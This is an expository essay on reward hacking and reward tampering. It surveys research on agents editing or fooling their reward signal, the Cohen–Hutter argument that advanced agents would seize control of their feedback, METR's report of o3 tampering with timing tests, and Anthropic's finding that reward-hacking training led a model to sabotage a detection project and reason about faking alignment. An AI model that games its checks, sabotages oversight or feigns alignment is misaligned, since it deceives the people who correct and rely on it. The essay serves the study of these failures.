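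An ordinary reward maximiser sets both switches to +1 and collects everything. An agent that judges by its present reward function behaves in one of two ways, depending on how it predicts its later actions. If it expects to follow whatever function it has later, it avoids the user, because a corrected agent would stop collecting rocks. If it plans as though it would keep following its present function, a correction makes no difference to the plan. It then neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and it ends up collecting diamonds as the designers intended.

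Everitt and colleagues say that the choice depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. The learning algorithm may also determine the choice. Q-learning, which estimates an action's value by assuming that the best actions will follow, may naturally ignore future corrections. Some versions of SARSA, which bases its estimates on the actions the agent actually takes, may naturally take those corrections into account and so give the agent a reason to resist them.

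The guarantees require that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that it score states of the world rather than later versions of itself. A robot might break the first condition if other people can inspect its reward function, since it could gain from altering the function to convince them that it will cooperate. If an agent anticipates corrections, the function must also contain no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change it just to learn from the user's reaction.

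None of this improves a bad reward function. A vacuum cleaner that earns a point per unit of dirt collected would not edit its program and would keep dumping dirt for 91 points, because its current program ranks dumping highest.

Scoring plans with the present reward function doesn't protect the function's inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees, which Everitt and colleagues compare to taping little pictures onto a camera lens. The present function scores the doctored image just as the later one would. If the agent uses the same camera to navigate, the pictures also hide things it needs to see, which gives it some reason not to add them. It loses that reason if the reward function has a separate camera.

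Bill Hibbard's solution is to score the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. A robot that has taped pictures of diamonds to its lens still has to predict what it would see without them, so it has reason to keep track of where the real diamonds are. Everitt and colleagues accept this, provided the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly. *Embedded Agency* similarly warns that its own solution could lead back to wireheading if the object recognition is only statistically decent.

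### The box and the camera

These remedies assume that engineers can give the agent a reward function for evaluating imagined futures. Often the agent only receives numbers and has to work out what they depend on. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent in this position would probably interfere with the numbers, however carefully its operators had chosen them.

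Cohen and Hutter explain the argument for a general audience in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, correctly reporting how good the world is. A camera reads the display, and the agent's reward is the number the camera sees. The agent's reward has always equalled both the number on the box and the number the camera sees, so either could explain it. The two explanations predict different rewards only if something comes between the box and the camera, so the agent has a reason to put a piece of paper there with a higher number on it. It then receives the number on the paper as its reward, concludes that the number the camera sees is what counts, and pursues that.

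The experiment can be worth running even if it is unlikely to work. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and it loses one step's reward, 0.6, by preparing the paper. If the reward depends on what the camera sees, a paper marked 1 adds 0.4 per step, or 400 in total. The experiment is therefore worth running as long as the agent gives that explanation a probability above about 0.15%.

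This argument assumes that the agent can form hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people can, plans rationally under uncertainty, has no strong initial bias against the camera explanation, and can run the test without giving up much. It also assumes that the agent has some way of interfering, which a program that can only choose chess moves may lack. Cohen and Hutter consider each assumption plausible for a very advanced agent.

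Their conclusion about human survival needs further assumptions. An agent that wants its camera to see a 1 forever can always spend more energy on guarding against asteroids or meddling people. They argue that if the agent could gain that much power, and if it would win a contest with humanity, it would leave people no energy to live on. University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* compares the agent to a heroin addict whose faculties are unimpaired. A reader can accept the experiment with the sheet of paper and still doubt the rest, which depends on how much control any agent could acquire and how far ahead it plans. If its return counted rewards only until the end of the day, it would have little reason to prepare for asteroids.

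Cohen and colleagues discuss short planning horizons as one way to avoid this problem. They also consider training agents to imitate people, having them choose randomly among the better actions a person might take, making them risk-averse, and inferring goals from human behaviour. They raise concerns about all of these.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes how a cautious agent would avoid the experiment. The agent keeps a set of plausible world models and assigns each plan the lowest value that any of them predicts. In one model, the reward depends on the camera's image, so covering the lens has a high value. In another, it depends on whether the operators are satisfied, so covering the lens presumably has a very low value. The agent uses the lower value, so it leaves the lens uncovered and never finds out which model is right. This protection works only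 if the set includes the second model, and the same caution would stop the agent from trying anything useful that has a low value in some plausible model.

### What training does with a reward

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes that training would normally produce an agent that is after reward in the first place. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, such an agent would choose to receive the reward and eat nothing. He argues that the usual training methods don't tend to produce this preference, and the reason lies in how they use the number. In a simple version of the method called REINFORCE, the change to the policy's parameters θ after an action *a* in state *s* is

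$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R-\bar R)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient at the end points in the direction that makes the action more likely next time. The parameters move in that direction if the reward *R* is above the average reward $\bar R$, and in the opposite direction if it is below. The size of the move scales with the difference between the two and with the step size α. The reward arrives after the action, and in the standard set-up the policy never receives it as an input. Turner describes reward as chiselling the network.

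Suppose a cleaning machine in training spends half its time cleaning, for a reward of 1, and half idling, for a reward of 0. At each step it also has a one in a billion chance of editing its reward program, which would give it a reward of 1,000. Training's expected push towards each behaviour is the behaviour's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average reward. This is 0.25 for cleaning and about 0.000001 for editing. In a million steps of training, there is about one chance in a thousand that the machine edits the program at all. A planner that maximised whatever reward it received, and whose world model included the reward program, would edit it straight away.

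A reward function is an instruction to a planner but not to a trained policy, which may contain nothing that corresponds to the function. The policy has whatever tendencies the training updates produced, and the reward function affects those only through the situations that came up in training.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), simple agents earned rewards for relieving internal needs. They ended their attempts with the needs relieved and the task unsolved, although solving the task was optimal at every setting the researchers checked. Whether they also went round loops that yielded a net reward depended on the task and on whether the learning algorithm rescaled the advantages. Nobody could have deduced either habit from the reward function alone.

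Training still selects behaviour that scores well. The boat in the lagoon did not need to want points, or anything else, for its circling to become more likely each time it hit a target. The same holds for language models that learn to give wrong answers a verifier accepts. An engineer who wants to know what a reward function will encourage should still look for its highest-scoring behaviours, then ask which of them the agent is likely to find by chance. If the machine above ever edited its program, that single edit would produce an update about 2,000 times as large as one for cleaning, and the machine might learn to keep doing so, as some of Khalifa and colleagues' models did with rewriting the test.

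Turner added in 2023 that the essay covers model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the world. *Reward Function Design* considers agents that instead plan with a learned value function, an estimate of future reward that training continually adjusts towards the actual reward. People who refuse an addictive drug because they fear addiction do something similar. Their brains' reward function would rate the drug highly, but their estimate rates it badly, and they act on the estimate. An alcoholic who takes disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, goes further and changes the reward function to agree with the estimate. This is good for the alcoholic, but a programmer whose agent edited its own reward function to protect what it already valued would be worse off, because the reward would correct the estimate only after the agent had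 carried out the plan.

Turner's argument therefore narrows Cohen and colleagues' argument without refuting it. A policy that does not try to work out where its rewards come from will not run the experiment with the paper. But an agent can run it without valuing reward for its own sake, as long as it uses past rewards to work out what counts as success and then pursues success. If tampering was never possible during training, a policy that pursued the task and a policy that pursued the reward would have behaved alike, so the updates could not have favoured either. If tampering was possible and increased reward, the updates would have favoured whichever policy tampered.

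### Would a clever system notice the mistake?

The remaining possibility is that the system follows its designers' intent. Richard Loosemore thought any sufficiently intelligent system would have to. He was criticizing a familiar story in which people program a superintelligent machine to make humans happy and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He argued that a machine able to do this would know a great deal about people, including that this was not what they meant. He also argued that a machine confused enough to think otherwise would make equally gross errors about everything else and never become powerful.

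In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Loosemore called this whole class of stories logically incoherent. He expected that if anyone built such a machine, it would immediately detect the fault in its own design. He also proposed motivating machines with a large number of weak constraints instead of one formula. A plan as strange as the dopamine drip would violate many of them.

Rob Bensinger had answered an earlier statement of the argument in 2013. He agreed that a superintelligent machine would understand what its designers meant, probably better than they did, but denied that this would change its behavior. If the machine chooses plans by the goal its programmers coded, the fact that they would hate a plan affects its choice only if the goal depends on that fact. In the later debate, a comment in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* identifies the point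 of disagreement. The machine can doubt any of its beliefs, including its logical ones, but it cannot conclude that the goal itself was a mistake, because it has only the goal to judge by.

Bensinger argued that designers who tell a machine to do what they mean must still supply criteria for "what we mean", because the machine's first version is not yet clever enough to know what the words refer to. An error in those criteria would affect every change the machine later made to itself. The finished superintelligence could write the criteria correctly, but they are needed before it exists.

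Bensinger has the stronger argument when the planner has a fixed cost. The robot that drove at a person so that she would jump aside could predict her fear perfectly and still prefer that plan, because its cost had no term for fear. Loosemore expects the machine to repair itself, but it could do so only if some part of it ranked plans by something other than the formula. His weak constraints would do that, but they are a different design, and he would still have to show that together they matched what people want.

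Language models have weakened Bensinger's point about timing. They learn from text what people generally mean by their requests before engineers train them to carry requests out, so a developer can state an intention in English to a system that already understands it. Some people take this as good evidence against the older worry, and point out that current models mostly do what users mean as well as understand it. Researchers can now test whether that understanding reliably governs the models' behaviour.

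### Models that know they have cheated

METR ran a simple version of the test in 2025 and described it in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. OpenAI's model o3 had cheated on tasks that METR set. In one, it was supposed to make a program run faster, but it tampered with the timing so that the program appeared fast. METR asked the model ten times whether its behaviour had followed the user's intentions, and it answered no each time.

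The model cheated far more often on some tasks than on others. METR found cheating in 39 of 128 runs on a set of machine-learning research problems, where the model could see how the scoring worked, and in 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks.

Loosemore was right that a capable system would recognise the mismatch, at least when asked. He expected this recognition to prevent the behaviour, and here it didn't. However, ten answers given afterwards are limited evidence, because a model may be able to identify cheating when it reads the record without having considered the question while it was working.

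A stated intention has some influence on what these models do, though how much depends on the model, so "knows but doesn't care" is also too simple a description of them. In tests by Roth and colleagues, an explicit instruction stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from opening the planted solution files and made Gemini 3.1 Pro open them less often. A system that pursued only the test score would have ignored the instruction.

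### The same reward with a different instruction

What a model understands about its designers' wishes can also affect what it learns from being rewarded, as MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a language model, early in its development, extra documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. One way is to make the program exit with a code that signals success before any test has run. They then trained the model on real programming tasks that Anthropic had used for its own models and knew to be exploitable.

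The model learned to cheat, as expected, and at about the same point in training it began to do worse on tests of quite different behaviour. When researchers had it work on code for a project meant to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of runs. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear more aligned with its developers than it was. Training had never rewarded either behaviour. Ordinary safety training in a chat format later made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked on longer tasks as an agent.

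The researchers then repeated the training, but told the model in the prompt that exploiting the tests was acceptable, in one version because it would help the developers understand their training environments. The reward function was the same, and the model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Telling the model not to cheat did not produce this reduction if it learned to cheat anyway.

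A plausible explanation is that the update strengthens whatever in the network produced the rewarded action. If the prompt forbids cheating, or the model can infer that its developers wouldn't want it, then part of what produces a cheat is a willingness to act against their wishes, which can show up elsewhere. If the prompt permits the exploit, the same actions earn the same reward, but the model is doing what it was told. This supports Turner's view that the reward function alone does not determine what a policy learns. The model's understanding of intent did not stop the cheating, but it changed what the cheating led to, a role that neither Loosemore nor Bensinger had discussed.

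Work in 2026 has questioned how much misbehaviour the permissive prompt removes. Riché and nielsrolf, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, suggest that a model trained under an unusual prompt may tie its behaviour to that prompt. It would then look well behaved in any test without that prompt, whatever the prompt had said. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues more generally that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour behind triggers in the context. The model that behaved well in chats and badly as an agent had already shown a similar pattern. The contrast between prompts in Anthropic's experiment is evidence that their meaning mattered, because a prompt forbidding the exploit is just as distinctive as one allowing it. To find out whether any misbehaviour remains, researchers would have to test the trained model in settings that closely resemble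 its training, both with and without the permissive line.

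## Learned and uncertain rewards compared with fixed ones

Anthropic's researchers changed the prompt but not the reward. Engineers can also change the reward, by fitting it to human judgements or by giving the agent several possible rewards to consider. How much either method helps depends on why the written reward differs from the intended one.

Specification error occurs when the form of reward function the designer chose cannot express the intent, whatever its parameters. Estimation error occurs when the form could express the intent, but the data are too few or too misleading to find the right parameters. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives both kinds of cause for why reward models are never perfect. Good human labels are scarce, and goals such as safety are hard to turn into a measurement.

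Suppose each step of vacuuming by a robot is worth 1 to its owner, but the noise is worth −3 whenever the baby is asleep, which is half the time. The best policy is to vacuum only while the baby is awake, which averages 0.5 per step. Now suppose the reward can depend only on whether the robot is running. If an engineer fits this reward to a million ratings, a step of vacuuming gets −0.5, the average of +1 and −2, and the robot never runs. If the engineer replaces this with any positive number, the robot runs all the time and its owner averages −0.5 per step. More ratings would not help, because no single number makes the robot run only while the baby is awake.

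Adding a variable for whether the baby is asleep lets the reward function represent the right behaviour. But if every rating was made while the baby was awake, the data contain nothing about noise during sleep, and the fitted value for that noise could be anything. A few ratings from nap time would correct this.

Hard-coding a reward removes estimation error, because nothing is estimated from data, but it does not reduce specification error. The designer chooses everything in a hard-coded reward, including its weights, so any gap between the written and the intended reward is specification error. A learned reward can have both errors, because people still choose which variables it uses and what question the raters answer, and the rest is estimated from data, which may be insufficient.

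### Optimising a learned reward too far

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effects of optimising hard against a learned reward. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

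One of their methods was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The other was reinforcement learning. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original, so that *d* grows as optimisation continues. The large model's score, measured from its starting level, closely followed these curves:

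$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α describes how quickly the score rises at first, and β how strongly the small reward model's faults lower it later. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at a score of 1 when *d* is 2, which takes about 150 answers. With 22,000 answers, *d* is 3 and the score has dropped to 0.75, although the small reward model gives the new choice a higher rating. Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline milder. This would be expected if most of the gap was estimation error, which it probably was here, since the judge and the reward models trained to imitate it were the same kind of network.

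The decline has the same cause as the winner's curse in auctions. Just as the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value, the highest-scoring answer is usually one that the reward model overrates. More bidders make the overestimate larger. Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-*n* and a family of similar methods, the average intended reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stricter. It may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They title the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", although steady improvement is one of the four possibilities. A single turning point is easy to search for, but the search requires some measurements of the intended reward.

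### Rubrics and the models that apply them

Many tasks now use rewards that fall between a program that checks an answer and a network that gives an overall score. In medicine, for instance, a developer can write a rubric for each question, with points for recommending an urgent scan or naming a drug's side effects. A language model then checks whether the answer meets each criterion. The reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns.

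In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated mistakes by the verifier from faults in the rubric, a distinction that roughly matches the one between estimation and specification error. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models, not used in training, graded the same answers by the same rubrics.

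Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The true shares may be higher, because a credit did not count as rejected if even one panel member agreed with it. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under the weak verifier in medicine.

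Both the weak and the strong verifier gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or was merely on the right topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. Under the weak verifiers, it stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the verifier's score kept rising almost to the end of training.

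Better verification did not fix what the rubrics left out. After medical training with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without one. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

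One possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to checking facts or avoiding faults. A rubric's author can list the facts that belong in an answer, but can hardly list every way it could be wrong or long-winded. The trained models wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained the model with different rubric weights. All the judges were also language models, and each configuration had only one training run.

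The strong verifier reduced the harm. Overall quality, judged without a rubric, fell by 0.95 points in medicine instead of 2.26, and by 0.31 in science instead of 1.65. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the strong verifier improved until the end of training, while the other peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, with about three quarters of the weight on things a response should include, so it could miss much of the same problem.

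### What an agent's uncertainty changes

An agent can be certain or unsure of its reward whether or not that reward is correct. If the reward is correct, certainty does no harm, and an unsure agent will pass up some opportunities. But uncertainty may help the agent avoid a disaster when the reward is wrong.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat a hand-written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, and should weigh that evidence according to the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths, but the robot encounters lava, which she hadn't considered.

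Suppose the reward is the sum of the weights of the squares the robot crosses, and Alice sets the weights at −1 for dirt, −2 for grass and 0 for lava. On the map she has in mind, the robot can cross either six squares of dirt or four of grass. The method first works out which route the robot would take on that map under her function. The dirt route scores −6 and the grass route −8, so the robot takes the dirt.

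It then asks how probable it is that Alice would have written this function if her real weights were *w*. The assumption is that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour on the map they are thinking about:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi\right)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the written weights, and $\tilde\phi$ counts the squares of each kind that the robot crosses on that map when it follows those weights. β measures how good a designer Alice is. Suppose β is 1 and she could only have written a function that leads to one route or the other. If she really dislikes grass twice as much as dirt, the chance that she would write a function leading to the dirt route is $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-8})$, or 88%. If she dislikes them equally, the grass route is worth −4 to her, and the chance is 12%. Her function is therefore good evidence that she dislikes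 grass more than dirt.

The function is no evidence about lava, even though it contains an explicit zero for it. Neither route on her map crosses lava, so the 88% is the same whether she would hate lava, like it or not care. By Bayes' rule, the robot's probabilities for lava stay where they were before it read the function.

Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to lava being worth +10, 0 or −10. On the new map, it can go straight across three squares of dirt and one of lava, or take a detour over six squares of dirt.

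| What lava is really worth | Straight across | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 7 | −6 |
| 0 | −3 | −6 |
| −10 | −13 | −6 |
| Average of the three | −3 | −6 |
| Worst of the three | −13 | −6 |

A robot that maximises the average reward across the reward functions it considers possible drives into the lava, just as it would if it took the written reward of zero for lava as correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the expected reward is always the same as planning with the average reward function. Uncertainty changes the plan only if the robot is cautious or can learn more before it acts. Their robot is cautious and chooses the plan with the best worst case, which here is the detour.

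A robot that chooses the plan with the best worst case across candidate rewards needs a reference point, because shifting each candidate by a different amount can change which plan it chooses. If the designer sets one option's value to zero under every candidate, the robot will choose that option unless another is better under all of them. In the experiments, using what the robot typically encountered on the training map as the reference point worked best.

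Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world where 5% of the squares on the new maps were lava. In one version, the robot had two sensors that had always agreed in training, but on the new maps one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that took the written reward literally could go to the lava, while a robot using the method went to a target that both sensors recognised. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, none of which indicated lava. The robot using the method again entered lava less often than the literal one. It did worse when the designer had defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target.

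The method requires an accurate record of which situations the designer considered. If Alice had considered lava and written 0 for it because the robot is heatproof, a robot with only the first map in its records would ignore a deliberate instruction. The candidate rewards must also include one close to her real reward, and they may not if they are weighted sums of the wrong variables. The method also assumes that her mistakes are random, but they may be systematic.

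The vacuum cleaner shows how much depends on these assumptions. If its designer imagined a machine with a sealed bag, rewarding collected dirt and rewarding clean floors would lead to the same behaviour, so a cautious machine would hesitate to dump its dirt. If she imagined a machine that could open its bag, the reward she wrote would lead to dumping there too. The method would then count this as evidence that she likes dumping, because it assumes she chose a reward function whose results would please her.

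Caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and expect that robots will need to ask their designers questions.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare a written reward to an incomplete contract, one that does not specify what the parties should do in every situation. Lawyers and economists have long dealt with such contracts. Nearly all contracts are incomplete because people cannot foresee everything, writing down every case would cost too much, and a court could not verify some of what matters.

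Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room when a vase stands in the way. A human worker would walk around the vase even though their contract doesn't mention it, because people fill the gaps in contracts from shared norms, as courts do if the parties disagree. The robot has only the reward for boxes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to draw on the same norms. Inverse reward design gives a robot a small part of this ability by having it infer what the reward's author intended, as a court might with a contract. The robot can then recognize that the reward doesn't cover vases, but it still can't learn from this method that people dislike broken ones.

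Contract economics also covers employers who can measure only part of a job. A large bonus for that part draws effort away from the rest, so a smaller one may get better work overall. For a machine, this would mean optimising the written reward less hard, which agrees with the results on weaker optimisers.

### How people repair rewards by trial and error

Most designers write a reward, watch what the agent does and adjust the reward, rather than inferring their own intentions statistically or consulting contract theory. Booth, Knox and colleagues report in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that 92% of the 24 reinforcement learning experts surveyed had designed their latest reward this way.

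Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design reward functions. All had research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning, and most were doctoral students. Their task was set in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, where an agent has 200 steps and should spend as many as possible not hungry. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Each participant had about an hour to choose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, together with a learning algorithm and its settings.

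A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of the participants added rewards for intermediate conditions, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, compared with 47% when they were as far apart as possible.

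One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and 1 for neither. An agent can earn more under these rewards by never eating, even though their ranking of the conditions looks reasonable. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. On a lucky trip, the agent walks to the food while only hungry, eats for ten steps while neither hungry nor thirsty, and walks back hungry and thirsty. This earns 2.7 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step. An agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 at nearly every step.

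Booth and colleagues identify this as the main cause of invalid rewards. Most participants (83%) talked about how good each condition was in itself, while 30% mentioned that the agent would add the rewards up. One participant who warned that the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water" still submitted a reward of 0.5 for being hungry and not thirsty, which failed in the hardest layout.

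Trial and error also fitted the rewards to particular algorithms. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded an earlier reward that did much better with some standard algorithm. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them. The rankings at discount rates of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated. A designer who sees a reward work has tested it with only one optimiser and may need a different reward for another.

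The study covered one simple task in short sessions, so its error rates may not apply to engineers who have months to work. It supports part of the reasoning behind inverse reward design, because many rewards expressed what the designer wanted in some layouts but not others. It also counts against that method's assumption that designers choose a reward for its results. Designers who rate conditions one at a time make systematic mistakes, and a robot that relies on this assumption will misinterpret what they want.

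### Correcting a written reward from feedback

Comparing two runs is easier than finding the right numbers, and Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such comparisons to correct a hand-written reward automatically. Their method keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction *g*:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

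The correction *g* starts at zero. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, then shows a person pairs of runs, one from this policy and one from a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. It then adjusts *g* to fit the person's choices. The method assumes that the person prefers one run to another with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the first run's return minus the second's.

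In the invented traffic example, blocking the slip road gave an average speed of 22.8 and merging gave 20. If those are the two runs' returns, the formula gives a 6% chance that a person will prefer merging. When people prefer merging, the method could either raise its reward or lower the reward for blocking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed the method to favour lowering the reward, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too high somewhere. A correction of −5.6 for blocking raises the chance to 94%. Where the written reward already agrees with the person's choice, the method tries to leave it unchanged. Both tendencies weaken over the rounds, in case the written reward was too low somewhere.

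Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, epidemic and glucose tasks from Pan and colleagues' work, and on a grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. Within the number of comparisons allowed, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, and it always finished better than the reference policy. Its advantage in the traffic task was not statistically significant. In the glucose task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse again.

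A formula for the intended reward generated all the comparisons, with some random noise. Real people may judge differently, and may miss problems in long runs, such as the 5,760-step runs in the glucose task.

In one version of the method, which also seeks out the most informative comparisons, the average shortfall per round is proven to shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds cut it tenfold. This guarantee requires the intended return to be a weighted sum of known features. The researchers tested a simpler version, which the guarantee does not cover. They proved that once the simpler version's policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free judgements on every pair of possible runs, from a person who judges each run by how far it fell short of the best available actions.

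They call the repaired reward unhackable at that point, but only with respect to the final policy and the reference policy. Skalse and colleagues' much less favourable theorem applies to sets of policies that contain every small variation of a policy.

The correction is a neural network, so it can represent preferences that the written formula could not. Using it therefore reduces specification error but reintroduces estimation error.

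### Optimising against a set of plausible rewards

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) neither change the written reward nor ask for further feedback. Like Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, they start from the correlation between the written and intended rewards under a reference policy. They consider every reward function that has this correlation with the written one, and train the policy to do as well as possible under whichever of them gives it the lowest reward.

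This sounds like an endless search, but the worst case has an exact formula. If a new policy raises the average written reward by *g* standard deviations, the average intended reward changes by at least

$$\rho\, g - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

standard deviations, where χ² again measures how much the new policy changes the frequency of each situation. Any policy that raises the written reward by *g* has to change these frequencies by at least *g*². Only the rest of the change can take the agent to situations where the two rewards disagree. With ρ at 0.8 and both *g* and χ² at 1, nothing is left over, and the formula guarantees an improvement of 0.8, compared with 0.5 from the earlier formula. With χ² at 4, it allows a loss of 0.24 instead of 0.25, which is hardly any better.

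Liu and colleagues compared their method with the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. The table gives the intended reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | Penalty | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Epidemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

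Worst-case training beat the reference policy in all five tasks, while the penalty did worse than it in the epidemic task. The penalty scored higher than worst-case training in three tasks, but it had an unfair advantage because its designers had tuned it using the intended reward. Preparing for rewards that turn out not to be the real one lowers performance on the real one, but Liu and colleagues' policies generally did better under the least favourable reward, as one would expect from their training.

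Someone still has to choose ρ, and the results depend heavily on it. In traffic, worst-case training gave the −750 in the table with ρ at 0.3, but −1,337 at 0.9, far worse than the reference policy. In the epidemic, 0.7 worked well and 0.3 gave −19.3. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose ρ when the correlation is unknown. They suggest estimating it from a sample of situations where someone has judged the intended reward directly.

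Like the earlier formula, this guarantee doesn't cover situations the reference policy never visits. The method relies on a neural network to detect when the agent is heading for such situations. In the epidemic and glucose tasks, the network flagged no such cases, but Liu and colleagues suspect it may have missed some.

A second version of the method narrows the set to weighted sums of known features, which makes the policy less cautious. In the epidemic test, it raised the intended reward from −11.0 to −9.9. It also shows which weights would hurt the policy most, so a designer can see which parts of the written reward to check. But when Liu and colleagues scored the policies with features missing from the written reward, such as the political cost of restrictions, this version lost much of its advantage.
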